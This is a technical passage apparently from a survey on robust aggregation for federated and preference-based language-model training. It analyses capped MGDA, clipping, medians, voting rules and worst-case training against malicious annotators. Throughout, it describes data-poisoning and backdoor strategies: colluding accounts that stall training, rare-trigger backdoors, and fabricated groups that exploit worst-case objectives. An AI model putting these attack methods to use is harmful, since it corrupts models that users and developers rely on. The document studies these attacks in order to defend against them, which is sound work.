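$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_k \lambda_k g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k = 1,\quad |\lambda_k - \lambda^0_k| \le \varepsilon.$$

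With $\varepsilon = 0$, the weights stay at their preset values and the result is the ordinary weighted average. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the band excludes no weights and the result is MGDA. For ten contributors with equal preset weights, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ keeps every weight between 0.05 and 0.15. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a weight can fall to zero but can't exceed 0.3.

Hu and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ in image-classification experiments without an attacker, and the results moved between those of averaging and MGDA as expected. Plain averaging reached the lowest average training loss, but on CIFAR-10 some intermediate values of $\varepsilon$ gave better average user accuracy when users' data differed. They suggest that the band also protects against malicious users, but they tested only attacks that inflate a loss and didn't examine how the protection depends on $\varepsilon$.

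Capped MGDA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in their 2026 framework, has only an upper limit, $C$. They derived it from conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes instead of looking only at the single worst one. Instead of the single smallest improvement, capped MGDA maximises the average of the smallest few. If this average covers a fraction $\tau$ of the $m$ contributors, the cap is

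$$C = \frac{1}{\tau m}.$$

With ten contributors and $\tau = 0.4$, the rule maximises the average of the four smallest improvements, and no weight can exceed 0.25.

The cap appears because the average of the $s$ smallest numbers is also the lowest weighted average we can form with no weight above $1/s$. Substituting this into MGDA's problem and swapping the maximum and minimum as before leaves

$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_k \lambda_k g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le \lambda_k \le C,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

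The rule is MGDA at $C = 1$ and the plain average at $C = 1/m$, where every weight must equal $1/m$. Hu and colleagues state that it becomes the plain average at $\tau = 1 - 1/m$, but their formula gives $C = 1/(m-1)$ there. With ten contributors, that cap is one ninth, so the rule could still give one contributor zero weight and the other nine equal weights.

### One attacker among four contributors

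Suppose three honest contributors submit the unit gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. MGDA returns $(0.8, 0)$, the midpoint of the last two. An attacker then adds $(-1, 0)$, and the result depends on the cap.

| Cap | Attacker's weight | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (plain average) | 0.25 | $(0.4,\,0)$ |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | $(0.28,\,0)$ |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | $(0.08,\,0)$ |
| 1 (MGDA) | 0.44 to 0.5 | $0$ |

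With a cap of 0.3, for example, the attacker and the two slanted gradients each get a weight of 0.3, leaving 0.1 for $(1, 0)$. The first coordinate is therefore $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.28$. The second is zero because the slanted gradients cancel.

The plain average does best in this example. Capped MGDA still minimizes the length of the combination, and a gradient that opposes all the others shortens it the most. The attacker therefore gets the maximum weight, which is more than an equal share unless $C = 1/m$. If the honest gradients were identical, the direction would be $1-2C$ times their common gradient for any cap below one half, and the plain average would again preserve the most progress.

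If the attacker submits the longer gradient $(-10, 0)$ instead of $(-1, 0)$, the plain average worsens to $(-1.85, 0)$, which raises every honest loss. Capping each contributor's weight at 0.4 gives zero, so training stops instead of raising those losses.

But a tighter cap can fail against the same attack. At 0.3, the three honest contributors can have at most 0.9 of the weight, so the attacker must get at least 0.1. The direction is then $(-0.22, 0)$, and a longer attacking gradient would make its first component more negative. Capped MGDA can give a contributor zero weight only if $C$ is at least $1/(m-1)$. A developer who wants a tighter cap also needs to normalise the gradients, as FedMGDA+ does.

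Colluders can also combine the weight each is allowed. With a cap of 0.3, two accounts that both submit $(-1, 0)$ can together receive up to 0.6 of the weight and stop training, even though the plain average of the five gradients is still $(0.12, 0)$. Submitting copies of a gradient has no effect on uncapped MGDA, but under a cap it raises the limit on that gradient's total weight.

### A bound on one contributor's influence

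Neither FedMGDA+ nor the capped-MGDA paper bounds how far one contributor can move a capped direction. The bound derived here is original and applies to unit gradients and a cap that the developer fixes in advance.

Suppose contributor $j$ replaces $g_j$ with $g_j'$, which changes the capped direction from $d$ to $d'$. Apply the weights that produced $d'$ to the original gradients, and call the result $e$. Only contributor $j$'s term differs between $e$ and $d'$. Its weight is at most $C$, and two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so

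$$\|e - d'\| \le 2C.$$

Similarly, applying the weights that produced $d$ to the new gradients gives a vector $e'$ with $\|e' - d\| \le 2C$. The same argument works for any permitted weights, so the capped hulls before and after the change (the sets of all permitted weighted averages) lie within $2C$ of each other.

Nearby sets can have shortest vectors that are further apart, so we also need the property that made every included loss fall under MGDA. A capped hull is convex, and therefore

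$$\langle d, e\rangle \ge \|d\|^2, \qquad \langle d', e'\rangle \ge \|d'\|^2.$$

Replacing $e$ with $d'$ in the first inequality lowers the left side by at most $2C\|d\|$. Replacing $e'$ with $d$ in the second lowers it by at most $2C\|d'\|$. This gives

$$\langle d, d'\rangle \ge \|d\|^2 - 2C\|d\|, \qquad \langle d, d'\rangle \ge \|d'\|^2 - 2C\|d'\|.$$

Adding these two inequalities and rearranging,

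$$\|d - d'\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \|d'\|^2 - 2\langle d, d'\rangle \le 2C\big(\|d\| + \|d'\|\big) \le 4C,$$

because an average of unit vectors is never longer than 1. Taking the square root gives

$$\|d - d'\| \le 2\sqrt{C}.$$

With 100 contributors and a cap of 0.04, one contributor can move the direction by at most 0.4, compared with 1 under MGDA and 0.02 for a normalised average.

The square-root bound can be loose. At $C = 0.01$, where the capped rule is the plain average, the formula gives 0.2, ten times the true limit. The proof extends to $q$ colluders, with a bound of $2\sqrt{qC}$. It also extends to FedMGDA+'s band, with $1/m + \varepsilon$ in place of $C$ when the preset weights are equal. If gradients can have any length up to $G$, the bound becomes $2G\sqrt{C}$. A Byzantine contributor can make $G$ as large as they like, which is another reason to normalise the gradients first.

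### The attack on ten clients

Hu and colleagues tested capped MGDA on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, under the attack that cut ordinary MGDA's accuracy to 21%. They sorted the photographs by class, divided them into blocks of 200, and gave each client ten blocks at random, so clients had different mixtures of classes and some had no examples of several classes. The clients trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 epochs with a step size of 0.01, using all their data at each step.

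In every epoch, the attacker reversed the gradient of one random client and added a little noise. Capped MGDA with $C = 0.1$ reached an average accuracy of 51.5%, close to the 54% reached without an attacker. When nobody attacked, the two versions of MGDA performed similarly.

Ordinary MGDA gave the attacker and the targeted client nearly half the weight each, so their gradients almost cancelled and the update was very short. Lower caps produced longer updates and higher accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that solving the ordinary MGDA problem and then clipping its weights to 0.2 worked less well than including the cap in the problem. Clipping both weights from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves them equal, so the gradients still cancel. Including the cap in the problem means that at least 0.6 of the weight must go to the other clients.

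These results don't establish that capped MGDA is better than plain averaging, because Hu and colleagues report no result for the plain average under this attack. Capped MGDA was also almost the same as plain averaging at the setting with the best reported result, a cap of 0.1. The attacker adds an eleventh gradient, and eleven weights of at most 0.1 can total no more than 1.1. Since the weights must sum to one, the rule has very little freedom to depart from equal weights of about 0.091.

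The attack was also fairly mild because it opposed a different random client each time. DualProj, which adjusts the plain average until it conflicts with no submitted gradient, also reached 51.5%, even though it still gives the attacker a veto. Always submitting the reverse of the honest average would be a harder test, because that attack stops the honest clients' progress under any rule with a full veto. With a cap of 0.1 and identical honest gradients, the same attack would shorten the update by only 20%.

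### What honest minorities lose

Capped MGDA can raise any contributor's loss, honest or malicious. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hu and colleagues tracked the smallest inner product between the update and any submitted gradient. It was often negative, meaning that the update conflicted with at least one gradient, and lower caps made these conflicts more severe.

The rule still protects large enough groups. Any weighted average of the contributors' gradients that respects the cap $C$ has an inner product of at least $\|d\|^2$ with the capped direction $d$. A group of at least $1/C$ contributors can share all the weight equally without exceeding the cap, so a small enough step lowers their average loss unless $d$ is zero. With a cap of 0.1, this covers every group of ten or more, including all contributors together, though the loss of individual members may still rise. Hu and colleagues prove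 that capped MGDA approaches a Pareto stationary point at the same rate as MGDA, but their theorem counts the attacker's loss as one of the objectives.

The exact cap can determine whether an update helps or harms an honest minority. Suppose three contributors submit $(1, 0)$ and a fourth honestly submits $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The plain average is $(0.6, 0.2)$. Its inner product with the fourth gradient is $-0.2$, so the update raises the fourth contributor's loss. A cap of 0.4 changes the direction to $(0.36, 0.32)$, which lowers all four losses. A cap of 0.3 gives $(0.52, 0.24)$, which still harms the fourth contributor. Any cap of at least 0.375 prevents this harm, but in the earlier example a cap of 0.4 allowed an attacker to remove nearly all of the honest contributors' progress.

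The number of attackers a developer plans for limits which minorities the cap can protect. With a cap of $C$ per contributor, $q$ colluders can stop training once their combined allowance $qC$ reaches one half, even if all the honest contributors agree. Preventing this requires a cap below $1/(2q)$, and under such a cap only groups of more than $2q$ contributors are guaranteed that their average loss will fall. If a developer with 100 annotators wants to withstand ten colluders, the cap must be below 0.05, and a sincere group of fifteen has no such guarantee.

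### Weight clipping in language-model alignment

RACO, Chen and colleagues' method for training language models on conflicting criteria, applies a similar limit. The user chooses a weight $w_i$ for each criterion, and the weights sum to one. RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an earlier method for training one model on several tasks.

In RACO's version, CAGrad starts from the weighted average $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It searches within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of this average for the direction whose smallest improvement is as large as possible. The result is

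$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i,$$

where the correction weights $p_i$ are non-negative, sum to one, and minimise $\langle G_p, g_0\rangle + c\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. The developer sets $c$, which is at least 0 and below 1, and $c = 0$ leaves the weighted average unchanged.

Chen and colleagues found that this correction can favour a criterion the user considers unimportant. Their version, CAGrad-Clip, replaces each $p_i$ with the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$. It then recalculates the mixture, rescales it to length $c\|g_0\|$, and adds it to $g_0$.

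In one example, two completely opposed criteria have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted loss starts at 0.46 and the less important criterion's loss at 1.41. CAGrad's initial correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the less important criterion dominates and the correction points partly against $g_0$. Clipping reduces the correction weights to 0.05 and 0.31, which makes the correction point almost the same way as $g_0$.

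| Method | Weighted loss, 1 step | Weighted loss, 100 steps | Less important loss, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| CAGrad-Clip | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.19 |

CAGrad-Clip reduces the weighted loss most in the first step, but after 100 steps the weighted average has reduced it slightly more. Clipping weakens CAGrad's protection of the less important criterion but improves the result on the user's chosen trade-off.

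The convergence theorem concerns that trade-off. Let $L_w$ be the weighted sum of the losses and $\ell_w$ the limit on how fast its gradient changes. With a fixed step size $\eta \le 1/\ell_w$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\min_{0\le t<T}\|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta(1-c^2)T}.$$

The gradient of the weighted loss therefore approaches zero, and any point where the parameters settle is also Pareto stationary. The losses needn't be convex. The proof works because the correction is always shorter than $g_0$ and so can't reverse it. The proof assumes $g_0$ is the exact gradient, but the algorithm estimates it from a random batch at each step. For two criteria, clipping provably never reduces the guaranteed decrease in $L_w$ from one step, and usually increases it when clipping changes the weights.

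The main summarisation experiment used 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, trained on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. People labelled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one won on conciseness. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs. RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than DPO on a weighted loss or AMoPO, another method without a reward model. With 80% of the weight on quality, RACO was the only method that also improved the Llama model's conciseness. Clipping helped most when the weights were far from equal.

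Results on safety were less consistent. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness and used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers. In 24 comparisons with the two other methods, RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% and was above 50% in 18. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, whereas RACO sometimes gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

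Chen and colleagues designed clipping to stabilise training and respect the user's weights, and didn't test it against malicious annotators. Even if every annotator were a separate objective, clipping wouldn't limit an attacker's influence, because rescaling can undo it. Suppose 100 contributors have equal weights, all submit $(1, 0)$, and $c = 0.4$. The update is $(1.4, 0)$. If one of them submits $(-1, 0)$ instead, CAGrad puts all the correction weight on that contributor. Clipping cuts this weight from 1 to 0.01, but rescaling restores the correction to its full length, and the update falls to about $(0.59, 0)$. With capped MGDA and $C = 0.01$, the update would fall only from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.98, 0)$.

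## Medians, trimming and voting rules when honest annotators disagree

Robust averages estimate what the average gradient would have been without the attackers, by limiting the effect of submissions that lie far from the rest. This works well against extreme gradients. But honest contributors with unusual views also submit gradients far from the rest, so these rules can remove the influence of honest minorities along with that of attackers.

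### Four robust averages

Suppose four honest contributors report gradients of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 for a model with one parameter, so their average is 1. A fifth contributor is an attacker.

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the reports for each parameter and takes the middle one. The *trimmed mean* discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest reports for each parameter and averages the others, where $f$ is the number of attackers the developer plans for. With $f = 1$, the results are:

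| Attacker's report | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-100$ | $-19.2$ | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Whatever the attacker reports, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.87 and 1.13.

Taking the median of each parameter separately can give odd results in higher dimensions. If three contributors submit $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the median is zero for every parameter, so none of their updates is applied.

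The *geometric median* uses whole vectors instead. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submissions. As with gradient normalisation, each submission pulls on the result with the same force, however far away it is.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns the submission with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors, where $n$ is the number of contributors and $f$ is the number assumed to be malicious. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Krum's guarantees assume honest submissions lie close together, which they don't when contributors' data differ. Bulyan has the same weakness, because it runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ submissions and then takes their trimmed mean.

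### Error against the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robustness by comparing a rule's output with the honest average. A rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any submissions and any set $S$ of $n-f$ contributors,

$$\|A(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average gradient in $S$. The right-hand side is a constant $\kappa$ times the variance within $S$. The developer doesn't know which contributors are honest, so the inequality must hold for every possible $S$. When honest contributors agree closely, the error must be small. When they disagree, the definition permits a larger one.

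The value of $\kappa$ depends on $r = f/(n-2f)$. The formulas below leave out constant factors, so they show how each bound grows but not which rule is most accurate.

| Rule | $\kappa$ | 10 attackers in 100 | 40 attackers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.13 | 3 |
| Either median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.27 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 0.13 | 2 |

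The bound for the trimmed mean falls to zero as the number of attackers does. The bounds for the medians and Krum stay near 1, because these rules can differ from the average even when everyone is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. In another example, the medians and Krum always followed the gradients of two classes of data and ignored the rest, so training can miss the best model even without an attack.

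Allouah and colleagues fix this with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. Before applying a robust average, the developer replaces each submission with the average of its $n-f$ nearest submissions, including itself. In the five-number example, with the attacker at $-100$, all four honest reports become 1 and the attacker's becomes $-24.35$, so the median is exactly 1. Mixing brings the medians and Krum to within a constant factor of the best possible $\kappa$ when attackers make up a small share of the total.

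The number of parameters, $d$, can also matter. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) defines robustness using distances instead of squared distances. Under this linear definition, the bound for the coordinate-wise median grows with $\sqrt d$, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters, while the bound for the geometric median doesn't depend on $d$. The squared definition gives a much better bound when there are few contributors, because the root-mean-square distance among $|S|$ honest contributors is at most $\sqrt{|S|}$ times their average distance. With 100 honest contributors, the extra factor is at most about 10.

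### The error that disagreement leaves

No rule can satisfy the definition if half of the contributors may be attackers. Suppose five of ten contributors report 0 and the other five report 1. If the first five are honest, they agree perfectly, so the output must be 0, but if the other five are honest, it must be 1.

Some error is unavoidable even with fewer attackers. Suppose eight contributors report 0 and two report 1, and the developer plans for two attackers. If the two dissenters are the attackers, the eight honest contributors agree, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the attackers could be two of those who reported 0. The honest average is then $2/8 = 0.25$ and the honest variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. An output of 0 has a squared error of $0.0625$, which is a third of the variance. Therefore, no rule can have $\kappa$ below $1/3$ here, and the same argument with $f$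 dissenters among $n$ contributors gives the lower limit $f/(n-2f)$.

By the same argument, if all but $f$ contributors agree exactly, every rule that satisfies the definition must give the minority of $f$ contributors no influence, even if they are sincere.

Over a whole training run, let $L_H$ be the honest contributors' average loss, and let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of their gradients at any setting of the parameters. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule finds parameters $\hat\theta$ with

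$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4\ell\,\big(L_H(\theta_0) - L_H^*\big)}{T},$$

where $\ell$ limits how fast the gradient of $L_H$ changes, $L_H^*$ is the lowest possible value of $L_H$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The losses needn't be convex. The second term disappears with longer training, but the first doesn't. They also cite an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for methods that rely on a robust average. Its proof constructs two training problems with different best models on which the robust average gives the same output, so any method must fail on at least one of them.

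The assumption of a fixed $G$ is restrictive. Suppose one contributor's loss is $\theta^2/2$ and another's is always 0. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, with variance $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow disagreement to grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2.$$

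Here $H$ is the set of honest contributors. The example satisfies this with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every problem of this kind unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is one half at $B = 0$, one third at $B = 1$ and one sixth at $B = 2$. Below the limit, the unavoidable error in the loss is at least $\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $L_H$.

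Suppose a share $p$ of the honest contributors have labelled pairs on a rare topic, all with the same gradient, and the rest have a gradient of zero there. Then $B^2 = (1-p)/p$, so this result requires the share of attackers to be below $p/(1+p)$. In other words, there must be fewer attackers than honest contributors who have labelled the topic. If 9 of 90 honest contributors have done so, ten attackers are too many, although they make up only a tenth of all contributors.

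### Attacks on robust averages

Crude attacks, such as random noise, reversed gradients and very large values, fail against most robust averages. More effective attackers submit gradients close enough to the honest ones to affect the result.

In *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024) developed a general way to design such attacks using the sensitivity curve, a classical measure of how far an added observation moves an estimate. They report that these attacks made most of the robust rules they studied ineffective, and that an earlier version broke every coordinate-wise rule they analysed. Allouah and colleagues also found that strong attacks defeated bucketing, a defence that averages random groups of submissions before applying a robust rule.

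The attacks may be harder for annotators to carry out, since they usually submit only labels, but they are consistent with the theory. A robust average limits the error to a multiple of the variance among honest annotators, so the bound allows an attacker to cause more error when honest annotators disagree.

### A limit on each voter's effect

In the five-number example, the attacker could barely move the median because the honest reports near the middle were close together, but when honest opinion is evenly split, one person can decide the result.

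Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study this problem for people who score a few items from a very large collection, such as social media posts. Some items may have no honest scores at all, so an honest majority overall doesn't protect them. They propose a property called *Lipschitz resilience*. A voting rule $V$ is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing any voter $j$ changes the score of any item $a$ by at most $L$:

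$$\big|V_a(\text{all voters}) - V_a(\text{all voters except } j)\big| \le L.$$

Therefore, $q$ malicious voters can move an item's score by at most $qL$. Replacing one voter's scores means removing the old ones and adding new ones, so it can move any item's score by at most $2L$.

Neither the mean nor the median has this property. One extreme report can move the mean anywhere. For the median, suppose a thousand voters give an item a score of 0, a thousand give it $2L$, and ties go to the value nearest zero, so the median is 0. One more voter who reports $2L$ moves the median to $2L$, which is twice the permitted change. The same happens with a million voters on each side, so adding honest voters doesn't solve the problem.

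The *quadratically regularised median* does have the property. It chooses the score $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_j |z - s_j|,$$

where $s_j$ is voter $j$'s score. Each voter pulls $z$ towards their score with a force of at most 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. Removing one voter changes the total force by at most 1, so $z$ can move by at most $L$. With $L = 0.1$, one voter who gives an item a score of 5 raises it from 0 to 0.1. Ten such voters raise it to 1, and it takes 50 to reach 5. Sincere supporters of an unpopular item face the same requirement.

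Voters also use different scales, which complicates the comparison. Suppose everyone agrees that four items deserve $-2$, $-1$, 1 and 2. One voter scores the first three as $-3$, $-2$ and 0, and another scores the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives the second item $1/3$ from one voter and 0 from the other, although they agree about it. *Mehestan*, the algorithm in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solves this in four steps:

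1. It rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each voter, it compares the gaps between their scores with the gaps in other voters' scores for the same items, and uses the comparisons to choose a scaling factor.
3. It compares the rescaled scores in the same way to choose how far to shift them up or down.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item with the quadratically regularised median.

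An attacker could try to distort other people's scales in the second and third steps, so Mehestan combines the comparisons with a clipped mean centred on a regularised median. The clipping range widens as more voters take part. With enough voters the result is the ordinary mean, but no single voter can move it far.

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is $L$-Lipschitz resilient and recovers preferences that everyone shares, up to a common change of scale. For recovery, every two voters must have scored at least two items in common, with each voter giving those items different scores. It is enough for each item to have more than

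$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

voters. In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the formula gives $128/L$, or 1,280 voters per item at $L = 0.1$. Stronger protection therefore requires more participation. The guarantee also covers only unanimous preferences. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover preferences that only a majority shares.

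In tests on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ was only slightly less accurate than without a limit when nobody attacked, and it tolerated malicious voters much better. When voters scored very few items, however, rescaling each voter's scores separately and taking the median worked better, because Mehestan had too few voters to compare.

For preference training, a limit on the score of each response addresses the promotion attack that Wu and colleagues studied, in which a few false labels raise one response above the others. An attacker with many accounts would still get an allowance of $L$ for each account. The limit on individual scores also doesn't prevent small changes to many scores at once, which could affect a reward model trained on Mehestan's scores.

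### Removing the incentive to misreport

Annotators may also lie to get a model closer to what they want. The Borda count, which common preference-learning objectives resemble, rewards this. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Each response gets a point for every rival it beats on each ballot, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two annotators falsely put A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins. With pairwise labels, they only have to claim that they prefer C to A.

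A training method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of annotators' average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses an annotator who disagrees with everyone else and falsely reports a strong preference about a feature that no annotator cares about.

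A strategyproof method, which completely removes annotators' incentive to misreport their preferences, can lose much of the achievable reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, no such method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. With ten annotators, that is 10%, however many labels they supply. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always choose one particular voter's favourite or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule can pick an option that is terrible for everyone else, and the second can be limited to two options that are nearly worthless.

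The *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* therefore allows a small incentive to lie and adds an assumption about the available policies. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it estimates the weights from that annotator's labels, with a region of uncertainty around the estimate. It then considers every coordinate-wise median of the weights that these regions allow and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those medians.

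The median removes most of the benefit of exaggeration. In the earlier example about answer length, the median request is 100 words whether the tenth person asks for 120 or 300. With several features, this reasoning requires the extra assumption that a policy can adjust each feature independently within some range. Real features of text are often linked. For example, more detail makes an answer longer.

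With $d$ features and $n$ labels per annotator, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by lying is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$c_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $c_i$ is small if the annotator's pairs provide information about every policy that could result. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain. The policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac dk} + c^*\,k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

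where $c^*$ measures how poorly the labels cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median in place of an average, and it shrinks as more annotators join. The second grows with $k$, so after doubling the number of annotators, each must supply four times as many labels to keep it constant. It keeps the factor $k$ even if all the annotators want the same thing.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose seven of ten annotators have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and three have a weight of $-1$. The average is $-0.23$, so reducing the feature would increase average reward, but the median is 0.1, so the policy increases the feature. Adding annotators with the same mix of views wouldn't change this. The bound assumes the median is close to the average, which is false for a population this skewed. Giving the three more influence would help them if they are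 sincere, but it would also reward anyone who falsely claimed a weight of $-1$.

A malicious annotator can still do harm under a strategyproof rule, because someone who sincerely wants a harmful model has no reason to misreport, and their labels still count.

### Excluding outliers or representing minorities

The best argument for excluding outliers is that poisoning attacks usually concern things most honest contributors have no opinion about. In the earlier example of a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase, MGDA gives the attacker half of the update. If nine honest contributors submit $(1,0)$ and the attacker submits $(0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(1,0)$, which blocks the backdoor. A rule that lets every small group change the model on its own topic also lets an attacker do so. A developer that excludes outliers can still recruit identified members of a minority to supply data separately.

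But small groups sometimes hold information that the model needs. Annotators who use African American Vernacular English, for example, are the most likely to notice and correct the dialect-triggered toxicity that Abbas and colleagues produced. If only one in ten contributors labels prompts in the dialect, their gradient is the $(0,1)$ in the example above, and the median discards the correction. This loss occurs in every round, whether or not anybody attacks.

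The annotators' role determines which argument is stronger, as Coyne's distinction suggests. Excluding a persistent outlier does little harm if annotators apply the developer's own guidelines, but if they represent the public, a robust average can remove the views the developer was trying to collect.

### Worst-case training and fabricated groups

Some methods protect minorities directly by training for whoever the model serves worst. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies this idea to trade-offs between criteria. In this paper, a "preference" is a set of weights that the user writes into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The paper's method, MAESTRO, trains one model for all such weights. During training, an "adversary", which is part of the algorithm and not a malicious person, shifts the choice of weights towards those with the lowest rewards.

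In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a fixed choice concentrated on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but left the model with a much narrower range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness. On the BeaverTails dataset, MAESTRO achieved a higher reward for the worst-served weights than any method Lee and colleagues compared it with.

Their lemma explains when average training neglects a small region. Suppose one policy gives a reward of $u+\Delta$ on most weights and $v-\Delta$ on a small region with share $\varepsilon$. Another gives $u$ and $v$. Here $\Delta$ is positive and $v$ is at most $u$. The first policy's average reward is higher by

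$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\Delta,$$

so average training prefers it whenever the region's share is below one half. Its lowest reward is smaller by $\Delta$, so worst-case training prefers the second policy, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

The arithmetic is the same if the two regions are groups of contributors. With $u = 0.8$, $v = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and a small group of 5%, the rewards are:

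| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (95%) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Small group (5%) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.785 |
| Lowest | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The lemma does not depend on whether the small group is genuine. The following extension to fabricated groups is original. Suppose an attacker controls the 5% and the rewards in that row come from false labels. The numbers stay the same, so worst-case training still chooses the second policy, and the honest 95% lose 0.1 each to benefit a group that doesn't exist. Because the group's size does not affect the lowest reward, one account is enough for this attack if the developer treats it as a separate group.

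An attacker can gain more by appearing more dissatisfied. Suppose training can transfer reward one-for-one from the honest group to the fabricated one. If the honest group starts at 0.8 and the fabricated group at 0.4, worst-case training stops when both reach 0.6. If the fabricated group starts at $-1$ instead, both end at $-0.1$. This resembles the inflated losses in worst-loss federated learning. Keeping every reward between 0 and 1 would limit the damage, but the honest group could still fall to 0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, which confirms that annotators can exploit worst-case training. In MAESTRO, annotators can't add a group because the developer chooses the criteria, but false labels could still corrupt the reward models.

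A compromise is to maximise the average reward of the worst-off fraction $\tau$ of contributors. Suppose the small group has a share $\varepsilon$ below $\tau$, so the rest of that fraction comes from the large group. Taking $\Delta$ from each member of the large group and giving $\Delta$ to each member of the small one changes the objective by

$$\frac{\varepsilon\Delta - (\tau-\varepsilon)\Delta}{\tau} = \frac{2\varepsilon-\tau}{\tau}\,\Delta.$$

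Training makes this trade only if $\varepsilon$ is more than $\tau/2$. With $\tau = 0.2$, a group of 5% no longer gets special protection, whether it is fabricated or sincere, just as under a weight cap. To protect only the sincere group, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as verified identities or a panel recruited from that minority.

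## Estimating which labels and annotators to trust

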